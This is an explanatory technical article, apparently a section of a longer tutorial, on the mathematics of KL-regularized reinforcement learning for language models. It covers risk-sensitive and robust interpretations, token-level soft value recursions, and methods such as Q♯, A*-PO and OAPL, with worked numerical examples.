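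The information cost is less literal for a fine-tuned model. After training, the model produces a response in one pass, without drawing and discarding seven others, and a token takes the same computation whether or not its probability has changed. Engineers usually set β without measuring computation. Ortega and Braun leave the link to running time and memory for future work. Their decision-maker also cannot reason about its own use of resources, since that would be a harder problem than the original one. It searches until its resources run out, and only an outside observer sees a trade-off, whereas training software estimates the penalty explicitly. The information-cost reading gives a reason to measure change by KL divergence, but it doesn't show that β KL measures the resources fine-tuning uses.

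### Reversing the sign

Replacing the chooser with an adversary gives the risk-averse certainty equivalent. For a payoff X with assumed distribution P,

−β log E_P[exp(−X/β)] = min over q of { E_q[X] + β KL(q ‖ P) }.

This is the previous identity applied to −X. The adversary chooses q to minimize the average payoff plus a penalty of β for every nat by which q departs from P, so extreme distortions raise the total instead of lowering it. With the fair coin at β = 0.5, the adversary cuts the chance of winning to 12%. The average payoff falls to 0.119 and the penalty adds 0.164, for a total of 0.283, which is the value the first section's risk-averse gambler placed on the coin.

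In the three-response example, the reference policy's gamble is worth 0.230 to the risk-averse gambler at β = 1. The variance term in the expansion becomes negative, but the third-cumulant term keeps its sign, so a long upper tail raises the gamble's value for both gamblers. This is why the risk-averse discount from the mean, 0.170, is much smaller than the risk-seeking premium, 0.469.

Economists use the adversary to represent distrust of a model. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (2004), Hansen, Sargent and colleagues study a decision-maker who has an approximate statistical model and fears that the data come from a perturbed version of it. Relative entropy (KL divergence) limits the perturbations, and the decision-maker looks for a rule that does well in a zero-sum game against an adversary who picks them. In *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic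 environments* (2018), Hansen and Miao trace the known connection between risk-sensitive and robust control to a relative entropy penalty.

The two sides of the identity describe people with different attitudes, which QuantEcon's online lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty* calls risk aversion and uncertainty aversion. A risk-averse person trusts the probabilities but dislikes variable payoffs, while an uncertainty-averse person is indifferent to variability but doubts the probabilities. Both assign the same value to the gamble, so we can't infer the attitude from the value alone.

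In finance, *Convex and coherent risk measures* (Föllmer and Schied, 2008) defines the entropic risk measure, in the notation used here, as β log E[exp(−X/β)]. This is the risk-averse certainty equivalent with its sign changed. It is the least capital that must be added to a position to make it acceptable, meaning that its expected exponential utility is at least that of holding nothing. The distributions q are alternative models of the market, and the penalty determines how seriously to take each one. *Convex Risk Measures* (Föllmer and Knispel) compares these models to stress tests and connects the approach to criticism, after the financial crisis, of relying too heavily on a single probability model.

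If X = −r, a loss of r, the entropic risk measure becomes β log E[exp(r/β)], which is the formula for V. A position that loses 0, 1 or 3 with the example's probabilities therefore requires capital of 0.869, the same number as the price when those amounts are gains. The average of exponentials emphasizes large values of r, which is optimistic when r is a gain and cautious when r is a loss.

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply the cautious version to language models. They split each response at tokens to which the model gave low probability, then compute the average training loss in each span. An adversary shifts weight toward the spans with high losses, subject to a limit of 0.01 on the KL divergence from the original weights. The worst-case loss is the minimum over β > 0 of β log E[exp(loss/β)] + 0.01β, so here the limit determines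 β. On coding tasks with Qwen3-8B, this version scored 2.7 percentage points higher than the same method without the adversary on LiveCodeBench but 2.4 points lower on HumanEval. The reward in these runs still includes a KL penalty toward the reference model, so a single run can train the policy to diverge from that model for higher reward while the adversary diverges from the original span weights to increase the loss.

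### An adversary who changes the rewards

In another reading, the adversary changes the rewards instead of the probabilities. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, prove that maximizing the KL-regularized objective is equivalent to playing a game against an imaginary adversary. The agent picks a policy, then the adversary reduces each option's reward but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the reduction. The adversary's best strategy makes every option equally good for the agent.

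Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turn the penalty into a limit. Let Δ(y) be the amount that the adversary takes off the reward of response y, with negative values for increases. The adversary may use any Δ for which

E_ref[ exp(Δ(y)/β) ] ≤ 1.

For every such change, a policy's average modified reward is at least its original KL-regularized objective. The proof uses the bound that the previous section derived from Donsker and Varadhan's formula, with Δ in place of the reward:

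E_π[Δ] ≤ β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The adversary can therefore lower the expected reward by at most the KL penalty already in the objective. The worst case is Δ(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which lowers the reward most for the responses whose probability has risen by the largest factor.

For the tilted policy in the example at β = 1, the worst case changes every response's reward to V = 0.869, as in Ortega and Lee's game. C's reward falls from 3, B's falls from 1 and A's rises from 0. A policy that always answers C is guaranteed only 0.004, so spreading probability over several responses offers some protection.

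Brekelmans and colleagues demonstrate the pattern in a grid world where an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the worst-case adversary lowers the reward for moving toward it and raises the reward for moving toward the water. A stronger penalty protects against larger changes but lowers the regularized objective, which is the guaranteed reward.

The guarantee covers fewer reward errors than the word "robust" suggests. The limit on Δ implies that E_ref[Δ] ≤ 0, since the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. A permitted change therefore never lowers the reference policy's average reward, and in the example's worst case it raises that average from 0.40 to 0.869. If A and B keep their rewards, the adversary cannot lower C's reward at all. But a reward model may overrate one unusual response without underrating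 any others. If C is really worth 0, the tilted policy earns 0.285 on average, about a third of the 0.869 guaranteed under permitted changes. Protecting against this kind of error requires explicit pessimism about the reward model, which a later section discusses.

### Why the same value is both risk-seeking and robust

V is above the average reward of the reference policy and below that of the tilted policy. It is also an exact certainty equivalent of both gambles, with opposite attitudes to risk. Multiplying the tilted policy's probabilities by exp(−r(y)/β) cancels their exponential factor and leaves π_ref(y)/Z. These terms add up to 1/Z. Hence

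−β log E_π*[exp(−r(y)/β)] = β log Z = V.

The values for the three-response example at β = 1 are:

| Source of the response | Average reward | Risk-seeking value | Risk-averse value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.869 | 0.230 |
| Tilted policy | 1.549 | 2.254 | 0.869 |

The risk-seeking description starts from the reference policy and treats its choice of response as a gamble. The gambler values this gamble above its average reward, and someone who can change the odds can achieve that value. The risk-averse description starts from the trained policy and assumes that an adversary can tamper with its probabilities. The adversary's best move is to restore the reference policy, which incurs a penalty of 0.469 and leaves an average reward of 0.40, for a total of 0.869. In Brekelmans and colleagues' result, the trained policy's probabilities are reliable and the reward function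 is uncertain. All three descriptions use the same reward, β and reference policy, so they describe the same preferences.

Ortega and Braun apply the exponential formula both to actions, which an agent chooses, and to observations, which it only anticipates. For actions, the risk-seeking sign describes an agent that improves its choices as far as its resources allow. For observations, the same sign describes an optimist who overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and the opposite sign describes a pessimist. An observer who trusts the model uses the ordinary average. The risk-seeking formula is therefore accurate when the policy controls the draw, but overestimates the reward when something else does.

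## From whole responses to single tokens

So far, we have treated the policy as choosing a whole response in one step. But a language model writes its response one token at a time, and each token limits what can follow. The objective, the tilted policy and the optimal value keep the same form at the token level, and every unfinished response has its own certainty equivalent. Several recent methods for training or steering language models work by estimating these certainty equivalents.

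### Generation as a decision process

A decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule for how each action changes the state. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation in these terms. The state *s* is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action *a* is the next token. Appending *a* to *s* gives the next state, *s′*. The process stops when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. The reward *r*(*s*, *a*) is usually zero until the last token, because the scoring procedure needs the complete response.

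The transition rule is deterministic, since adding the same token to the same text always gives the same new text. The only randomness comes from the model's own sampling, whereas a robot's next position also depends on friction and wind.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, point out that training algorithms differ in which view they take. RLOO treats the response as one action, while PPO, the standard algorithm of early RLHF, treats every token as an action. Both can optimize the same objective because the KL penalty splits exactly into penalties on single tokens. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio is a sum:

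log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = Σ_t log( π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ).

Now average over responses drawn from π. For each position t, averaging over the next token while holding the earlier text fixed gives the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. Averaging over the earlier text then gives the chain rule:

KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) = E_π[ Σ_t KL( π(· | s_t) ‖ π_ref(· | s_t) ) ].

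The earlier text comes from the fine-tuned policy, so a large disagreement between the models adds little to the penalty if it follows text that this policy rarely writes. The equality also requires every token's penalty to count in full. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms use a discount factor that gives later events less weight, which would penalize late departures from the reference model less than early ones. Brown and colleagues therefore set the factor to 1 for language models.

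### The soft Bellman recursion

Suppose that only one token remains to be chosen. The problem is then the one solved earlier for whole responses, with tokens in their place. One token earlier, the model faces the same problem again, except that each token is now worth its immediate reward plus the best value attainable afterward. Working backward to the prompt gives the soft Bellman recursion:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′),

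V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp( Q(s, a)/β ),

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β ),

with V = 0 once the response is complete. V(s) is the soft value, the best expected reward minus KL penalty from s onward. Q(s, a) is the same quantity once the model has chosen a, so it leaves out the penalty on a itself. The word "soft" distinguishes the recursion from the ordinary Bellman equation, which takes the maximum over actions where this one takes the logarithm of an average of exponentials.

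Dividing V by β and exponentiating removes the logarithm:

exp(V(s)/β) = Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp(r(s, a)/β) exp(V(s′)/β).

The right-hand side is an ordinary average over the reference policy's next token. The same equation holds at s′, so it can replace exp(V(s′)/β), and so on until the response ends. The rewards add up in the exponent and the token probabilities multiply into the probability of the full continuation. What remains is a single average over the ways in which the reference policy might finish the text:

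V(s) = β log E_ref[ exp(R/β) | s ],

where R is the total reward from s onward. At the start of the response, this is the optimal value of the previous section.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) state this as a theorem in *Q♯* for any process with deterministic transitions, along with the matching formula for Q. They credit the result to Piché and colleagues (2018), who studied planning, and to Li and colleagues (2024) and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues (2024), who studied diffusion models. They trace the recursion to Ziebart and colleagues (2008). The same exponential substitution made Todorov's control problem linear.

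The unrolling works only if each token leads to exactly one next state. In the general recursion, Q(s, a) contains the average of V over the possible next states, so exponentiating it gives the exponential of the average of V(s′)/β, while the unrolling requires the average of exp(V(s′)/β). This difference matters when users or tools reply at random.

### The three-response example in two tokens

Suppose that response A begins with the token "a", while B and C begin with "b" and differ only in the second token. The reference policy starts with "b" 30% of the time. It then continues to B with probability 0.25/0.30, or 0.833, and to C with probability 0.167. At β = 1, the recursion gives:

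| Choice | Reference probability | Value once chosen | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token "a" | 0.700 | 0 | 0.294 |
| First token "b" | 0.300 | 1.725 | 0.706 |
| B, after "b" | 0.833 | 1 | 0.404 |
| C, after "b" | 0.167 | 3 | 0.596 |

The value of "b" is log(0.833e + 0.167e³) = 1.725, compared with an average reward of 1.333 if the reference policy finishes the response. The value of the prompt is log(0.7 + 0.3e^1.725) = 0.869, as before. Multiplying the tilted probabilities along the path to C gives 0.706 × 0.596 = 0.421, also as before. The divergences follow the chain rule. The first token's divergence is 0.350, the second's is 0.468, and the policy reaches the second choice 70.6% of the time, so the total is 0.350 + 0.706 × 0.468 = 0.680.

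The root calculation treats "b" as if it gave a sure reward of 1.725, the certainty equivalent of the gamble that follows it. Nesting certainty equivalents this way gives the same answer as computing one certainty equivalent over all three outcomes, so it makes no difference whether the gambler learns the first token early or learns only the final reward. Some other rules for valuing gambles lack this property. For example, adding half the variance to the mean gives 0.67 when applied once to the three rewards but 0.756 when applied token by token.

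### A language model as a soft Q-function

A language model's network outputs a score for every possible next token, called a logit. Software divides the logits by a temperature, exponentiates them and normalizes the results to get probabilities. The optimal policy has the same form. Rafailov and colleagues use a version of Q that includes the reference term β log π_ref(a | s), and with that definition

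π*(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β ).

If the temperature is β, the logits can serve as Q and the normalizing term as V. "From r to Q*: Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function" proves that, under mild assumptions, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function in the token-level process, so every language model is the optimal policy for some reward on tokens.

This claim applies equally to an untrained network with random weights, so it is weaker than it may sound. Rafailov and colleagues note that the implied reward may be badly behaved. Adding a constant to every logit in some state changes the implied reward but not the policy, so we can't tell from the probabilities alone what a model was trained to do.

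The result is more useful for direct preference optimization, which the original derivation treats as a choice between whole responses. Rearranging the recursion gives, for the optimal policy,

β log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

Each token's log-ratio therefore measures how much that token changes the value. In the example, "b" raises the value from 0.869 to 1.725, and its log-ratio is 0.856. The token that completes C turns a value of 1.725 into a reward of 3, and its log-ratio is 1.275. The two add up to 2.131, the log-ratio of the whole response C. Intermediate values cancel in such sums, so deriving the method from tokens gives the same loss as deriving it from whole responses.

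According to Rafailov and colleagues, this explains why a model trained only on comparisons of whole responses can assign some credit to individual tokens. That credit reflects how much a token improves the response's prospects, but it doesn't show which tokens were rewarded. Adding 1 to the reward for the token "b" and subtracting 1 from the reward for the token after it would leave every log-ratio unchanged.

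Brown and colleagues base a training algorithm on this relationship. They define Q as β log(π/π_ref) plus a value that the network also outputs, then train Q to match estimates of the future reward minus penalties. Training Q also trains the policy, so the policy needs no separate loss. They prove that the updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO. In tests with one-billion-parameter models on summarization and dialogue, the algorithm optimized the objective about as well as PPO with the same computation per update, and an AI judge preferred its responses more often.

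### Learning the reference model's rewards

The recursion defines V through later values, which are also unknown. Algorithms that learn V from the recursion must therefore train a network partly on its own predictions, which is often unstable. The unrolled formula avoids this problem because it depends only on the rewards the reference policy would earn from each point. That policy is fixed, so its rewards are a fixed target for ordinary supervised learning.

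Zhou and colleagues built their algorithm, Q♯ ("Q sharp"), on this idea. It leaves the reference model's weights unchanged. A smaller network predicts the distribution of the final reward for each candidate token, assuming that the reference model writes the rest. The algorithm converts this prediction into a soft value and uses it to reweight the reference model's next-token probabilities. To produce training data, the current guided policy starts a response, the reference model takes over at a random point, and the algorithm records the final reward. Starting with the guided policy makes the training text similar to the text the network will process in use. Each round adds the new data to the old and retrains the network. The same trained network works for every β, because β enters only when the prediction is converted into a soft value.

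For problems with right and wrong answers, the distribution is a single number p, the reference model's chance of finishing correctly. The formula then multiplies a token's reference probability by

1 + p(exp(1/β) − 1).

At β = 0.1 the exponential is about 22,000, so the factor is nearly proportional to p unless p is tiny. A token that leaves a 10% chance of success gets about ten times the boost of a token that leaves a 1% chance.

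Zhou and colleagues first tested Q♯ on a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central node and the model must write the path to a given goal. Ordinary next-token training teaches the model a shortcut, which is to pick the first step at random and follow that path to its end. With five paths, this works 20% of the time. Q♯ came close to 100%, while further training with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, or with RPO, a variant of direct preference optimization, did no better than the shortcut. Direct preference optimization scored zero because it lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected paths.

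So did controlled decoding, an earlier method that guides the model by the average reward instead of the soft value. The puzzle doesn't distinguish the two methods, probably because once a model has learned the shortcut, its first step almost determines whether it succeeds. When an outcome is certain, its average and its certainty equivalent are the same.

The mathematics tests separate them better. Zhou and colleagues used Llama 3 and 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters as references, a one-billion-parameter network to guide them, and β = 0.1. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems and MATH contains harder competition problems. The first three columns of numbers show the percentage of problems solved in one attempt:

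| Model and test | Reference alone | Average-reward guidance | Q♯ | KL, average-reward guidance | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ scored only 0.6 to 2.2 points higher than average-reward guidance, but it diverged from the reference model less than half as far in three of the four tests and about half as far in the other. The same small network also raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a three-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%. As published, controlled decoding is also trained differently from Q♯, with a fixed dataset and a squared-error loss, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the formula. In a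 separate test, replacing Q♯'s loss with squared error lowered its score by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2 points on MATH.

### Why the average reward is the wrong guide

Controlled decoding multiplies each token's reference probability by exp(m/β), where m is the average reward if the reference policy finishes the response. This is correct for the last token. For earlier tokens, m is calculated as if the reference policy will choose every later token, although the guidance will steer those tokens too. Controlled decoding therefore undervalues a token that can lead to a rare but excellent continuation, which later guidance could make common.

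Zhou and colleagues prove that the error can persist however small β becomes. In their example, the left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the reference policy gets a reward of 1 only 5% of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.05. Suppose the reference policy takes each branch half the time. At β = 0.1, the right branch has a soft value of 0.70, and the optimal policy chooses it 99.8% of the time. Average-reward guidance goes left 62% of the time, even though it would get the reward of 1 more than 99% of the time if it went right. Weakening the penalty by lowering β to 0.01 makes the policy worse. It then goes left 99.3% of the time, and its expected reward falls from 0.44 to 0.11.

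They also show that average-reward guidance can diverge further from the reference than the optimal policy does. As β approaches zero, the divergence of average-reward guidance approaches log(1/p_L), where p_L and p_R are the reference probabilities of going left and right. Their limit for the optimal policy, log(1/p_R), counts only the choice of branch. Including the second choice makes it log(20/p_R), so average-reward guidance diverges further in this example only if p_L is below 1/21, or about 5%.

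The average-reward formula can also push too strongly. At β = 0.1, if two tokens leave success chances of 90% and 10%, the exact formula favors the first by a factor of 9, while the average-reward formula favors it by e⁸, or almost 3,000. For chances of 10% and 1%, the factors are about 10 and 2.5. Average-reward guidance is thus too strong where success rates differ widely and too weak where every option is unlikely to succeed. The excessive push may be why its divergence grew so quickly on GSM8K when Zhou and colleagues lowered β, until its accuracy fell below that of the unguided model.

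*PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) makes a related approximation, using preferences instead of a reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' rewards is the log-odds that one is preferred to the other, so PITA can compute the soft value from the log-odds that a continuation is preferred to a fixed alternative, the reference model's most predictable continuation. The exact formula requires the whole distribution of preference probabilities, but the practical algorithm predicts only their average and converts it to log-odds. When β is 1 or less, this understates the value of tokens whose continuations vary in quality. PITA still performed about as well as Q♯ with a known reward, and better than Q♯ with a reward learned from preferences.

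### Estimating log Z from a few samples

Fine-tuning can also use the soft value at the prompt alone, V(x) = β log Z(x). As in the derivation of direct preference optimization, the optimal policy satisfies

β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = r(x, y) − V(x)

for every response. With an estimate of V(x), training becomes a regression in which the network adjusts its log-ratios to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. If the estimate is exact, the optimal policy makes this difference zero on any set of responses, including ones that an older model wrote.

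Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, estimate V(x) before training starts. Their algorithm, A*-PO, draws N responses per prompt from the reference model and computes

V̂(x) = β log( (1/N) Σ_i exp(r(x, y_i)/β) ).

The average inside the logarithm is an unbiased estimate of Z, but V̂ is a biased estimate of V. The logarithm is concave, so underestimates of Z lower it more than equally large overestimates raise it, and V̂ is too low on average. The bias can be severe when success is rare. For a prompt that the reference model solves 5% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the values are:

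| β | Exact V | Average estimate, 8 samples | Average estimate, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 0.1 | 0.701 | 0.271 | 0.572 |

Eight samples contain no correct answer 66% of the time, and the estimate is then 0 at any β. At β = 0.1, one correct answer among the eight gives an estimate of 0.792, which is too high. When β is small, V depends on rare successes, which a small sample usually misses. Brantley and colleagues' error bound reflects this. It shrinks as N increases and grows with the smaller of exp(1/β) − 1 and 1/p, where p is the lowest success rate on any prompt.

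The experiments use N = 8 and two penalty weights: 0.5 for the estimate, to keep it stable, and 0.001 for the regression, to let the policy increase its reward. The theory, however, assumes a single β. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, an exact V̂ at the larger weight would require the log-ratio of a correct answer to be 861 nats, which would put its probability far above 1. No policy can fit such a target, so the regression only raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones until training stops.

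Even so, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way on MATH solved 76.2% of a 500-problem test, compared with 74.4% for PPO and 73.2% for GRPO. Training took 11 hours, while the other two methods took more than 20, and the model diverged less from its reference. In tests on a smaller model, accuracy improved with more samples per prompt but leveled off at about eight. Discarding prompts whose eight sampled answers were all wrong cut training time by 28% without lowering accuracy.

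*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) uses the same estimator with a moving reference. Large training systems often generate responses with a copy of the model that lags behind the one being trained. The paper's algorithm, OAPL, uses this lagging copy as the reference and penalizes divergence from it, so the responses already generated are exactly the samples the formula needs. OAPL does not penalize divergence from the original model. On coding problems, with a copy that lagged by about 400 updates, OAPL matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 generated responses, while DeepCoder used about 650,000. The DeepCoder score in this comparison is lower than the published 60.6%, which Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce.

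The Chinese company Moonshot AI took a simpler route for its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models by replacing V(x) with the average reward of the sampled responses. The two are close when β is large, but training usually uses a small β. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, worked out what the shortcut optimizes. With unlimited samples, its solution maximizes the KL-regularized objective minus a second penalty, a multiple of

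χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_ref[ (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² ],

where the reference is the policy from the previous round. Squaring the probability ratio makes large increases expensive. The multiple adjusts itself to the rewards. When answers are right or wrong and the success rate is p, it approaches p(1 − p)/2 as β shrinks, so this second penalty remains even when the KL penalty has almost disappeared.

For example, with a success rate of 10% and β = 0.05, the exact tilted policy would answer wrongly about twice in 100 million attempts, while the shortcut's solution would still be wrong 10% of the time. The shortcut's smaller update helps when there is too little data to justify a drastic one. Xu and colleagues find that the direct estimate of log Z becomes reliable only when the number of samples per prompt exceeds roughly 1/p, which is 20 samples at a success rate of 5%. In their experiments with 16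 samples per prompt, training with the direct estimate was highly unstable and could collapse, even at a much larger β. Training with the average reward stayed stable. On two sets of AIME mathematics competition problems, it raised the average score of a 30-billion-parameter model to 44.0%, compared with 32.2% for GRPO and 44.0% for GSPO, a more stable variant of GRPO.

These results seem to conflict with those of Brantley et al. and Ritter et al., who trained successfully with the direct estimate. The choice of β probably explains much of the difference. A*-PO estimates V with a β 500 times the one in its regression. OAPL also uses two values of β, and for mathematics its developers tried 1 and 5 in the estimate but 0.01 and 0.001 in the regression. The Kimi average is the same estimate with an infinite β. All three therefore avoid estimating V at the small β that governs the policy, where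 V is closest to the best possible reward and hardest to estimate from samples.

Another option is to learn log Z during training. FlowRL (Wang and colleagues) trains a small three-layer network alongside the policy to predict it. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) shows that two research communities had arrived at the same loss in this way. The first called the learned quantity a partition function and the second called it a soft value, but the two differ only by a logarithm and the factor β. An earlier paper had reported that KL-regularized reinforcement learning failed on a toy problem that the first community's method solved. Deleu and colleagues traced the failure to rewards for individual steps that did not add up to the intended final score, which changed the tilted distribution. With corrected rewards, a basic reinforcement-learning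 algorithm recovered the target as accurately as that method had.

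## Why the formula is harmless when the model chooses every token

A gambler who pays more than the average for a lottery ticket will lose money in the long run. The formula for V assigns a value above the average in the same way, yet it describes a policy that loses nothing by it, provided that the model writes the whole response itself. The argument has three premises:

1. An appetite for risk does harm when an agent stakes an outcome on something it doesn't control, such as a coin, a market or another person.
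2. When a model writes a response alone, its own sampling is the only source of chance. Each token leads to exactly one new text, and each complete response has a fixed reward.
3. Training sets the probabilities of that sampling, subject to the KL penalty.

The model therefore takes no gamble against the world. The reference policy's rewards vary across options, and the model can choose among them. A model that takes no gamble can still do badly because the reward is wrong, which a later section discusses.

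Maddison, Lawson and colleagues (2017), in *Particle Value Functions*, make a similar point about deterministic environments, where an agent can exactly repeat any sequence of actions that once earned a reward. They write that rare rewards in such environments are rare "only due to our current policy". They also state that the identity behind V, in which the best KL-regularized value equals the reference policy's risk-seeking certainty equivalent, holds if the agent fully controls what happens next, but not necessarily if the environment is random. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, draws the same distinction using a Bayesian approach, with a recursion that becomes optimistic only when the next state is random.

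*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) uses a single objective with one KL term for changing the policy and another for changing the probabilities of the next state. The second term sets the controller's attitude to risk, because its weight can have either sign, which makes the controller optimistic or pessimistic, while the weight on the policy term is always positive. When the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next text, there are no transition probabilities to change, and only the policy term is left.

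### A fork that the model settles

Suppose β is 0.25 and a response can open with token S or G, which the reference policy picks equally often. S earns a reward of 1. After G, the model writes one more token, either one that earns 1.6 or one that earns 0, and the reference policy also picks these two equally often.

G looks like the worse opening, since the reference policy earns only 0.8 on average after it. But its soft value is

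0.25 × log(0.5 × exp(1.6/0.25) + 0.5) = 1.427,

compared with 1 for S, so the tilted policy picks G with probability 0.847. If both continuations of G earned 0.8, with the same average and no spread, it would pick G only 31% of the time. Judged by its first token alone, the policy appears to be paying for risk.

After G, the tilted policy picks the continuation worth 1.6 with probability 0.998. This reduces the standard deviation of the reward after G from 0.8 under the reference policy to 0.065. Over the whole response, the chance of zero reward falls from 25% to 0.14%. The model chooses G because it also chooses the next token and can take the better of the two continuations. This makes the spread valuable, unlike the spread of a lottery, where the buyer can't change the odds after buying a ticket.

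Ortega and colleagues interpret the certainty equivalent as a value that rises with the agent's degree of control. The value of G is the reference average of 0.8 when the model has no control, and it approaches 1.6 as β approaches zero and the penalty for control vanishes. At β = 0.25, the model can steer but incurs a KL penalty for doing so, and the value is 1.427.

The improvement in the fork follows from a general result. The tilted policy multiplies the probability of every response by exp((r − V)/β), which makes responses with rewards above V more likely and those below V less likely. The chance of earning more than any given amount is therefore at least as high under the tilted policy as under the reference policy. Anyone who prefers more reward to less would choose the tilted policy's rewards over the reference policy's, however much they dislike risk.

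### Three quantities with similar formulas

Much of the confusion about risk comes from treating three quantities as one:

- The KL-regularized objective, J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), scores a policy. It is linear in the reward, so it is neutral toward risk.
- The certainty equivalent of the reference policy's reward, V = β log E_ref[exp(r/β)], is a single number. It doesn't depend on the policy in training.
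- An exponential-utility objective, U(π) = β log E_π[exp(r/β)], also scores a policy, but it applies the exponential to that policy's own rewards. Here β sets the curvature of the utility function, and there is no penalty.

The fork shows how they differ. The last column gives the risk-averse version of U, −β log E_π[exp(−r/β)].

| Policy | Average reward | J | U, risk-seeking | U, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
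| Reference policy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.295 | 0.337 |
| Always S | 1 | 0.827 | 1 | 1 |
| Always G, then 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.253 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Tilted policy | 1.506 | 1.295 | 1.562 | 1.295 |

V is 1.295, which appears in the J column as the tilted policy's score and in the risk-seeking column as the reference policy's certainty equivalent. The two versions of U give the reference policy very different scores, but both give their highest score to the policy that always earns 1.6.

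This agreement holds whatever the numbers and for any increasing utility function u, not just the exponential. A policy's expected utility is a weighted average of u(r(y)) over its responses. That average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term only if all the probability is on responses with the highest reward. Risk-averse and risk-seeking utility functions therefore lead to the same choice. Risk attitudes affect choices only when outcomes are uncertain, and here each response has a fixed reward.

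Maximizing U can make the trained policy's rewards more variable during training, but at the optimum every response earns the maximum reward and the variance is zero. The expansion in *Beyond Expectation* (2026) might suggest otherwise, because to first order its exponential-utility objective is the average reward plus a bonus for the variance of the trained policy's own rewards. In the notation used here, that bonus is variance/(2β). V has an expansion of the same form, but with the variance of rewards under the fixed reference policy.

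### Risk-seeking as a training aid

The attitude to risk can still affect whether training finds the best response. In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) train on U itself. They first test a choice among 100 actions with fixed rewards, where the best action earns 1.0 and a separate peak earns 0.6. The policy starts concentrated on the lower peak, as a pretrained model might favor a familiar but mediocre method. Its reward stayed at 0.6 when trained on the average reward, but reached 1.0 when trained on U with β at 0.25 or less (β here is the inverse of their parameter).

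They also prove that a gradient step on the average reward can make the best action less likely. Suppose a policy gives the best answer, worth 1, with probability 1%, a mediocre one worth 0.6 with probability 79%, and a bad one worth 0 with probability 20%. The average reward is 0.484. If each answer has its own adjustable score, a small step lowers the probability of the best answer, because the mediocre answer also beats the average and its score rises far more. A step on U at β = 0.1 raises the probability of the best answer. Making β smaller helps only up to a point, after which the gain from each step shrinks.

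On six mathematics benchmarks with five language models, the method consistently raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct, compared with standard GRPO. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed the same or improved.

Maddison and colleagues found a similar effect in a grid world where the outcome of every move is certain. The agent earns 100 at the goal, loses 100 if it steps off a cliff and loses 1 for most other moves. The best route runs along the cliff edge, which is safe for an agent that never makes a wrong move. But an agent that moves at random usually falls, so early in training the route has a very low average reward. Training on average reward never solved the task, even with 64 agents, while training on an approximation to the risk-seeking objective did. In both studies, risk-seeking helps because the danger comes from the untrained policy and disappears with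 training.

### Why the KL-regularized objective prefers mixtures

J is neutral toward risk in the reward, but it is not an expected utility over responses. Suppose two responses, A and B, both have reward 1, and the reference policy picks each half the time. At β = 0.25, always answering A scores 0.827, and so does always answering B, because the KL penalty is β log 2 for each policy. Choosing between A and B with a fair coin flip scores 1.

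No expected-utility maximizer could have these preferences. If A and B have the same utility, any mixture of them has that utility too, so the coin flip could not be strictly better. Ortega and colleagues trace the difference to the form of the objective. Expected utility is linear in the policy's probabilities, so some deterministic policy is always among the best, whereas the KL term is curved, which usually makes the best policy a mixture.

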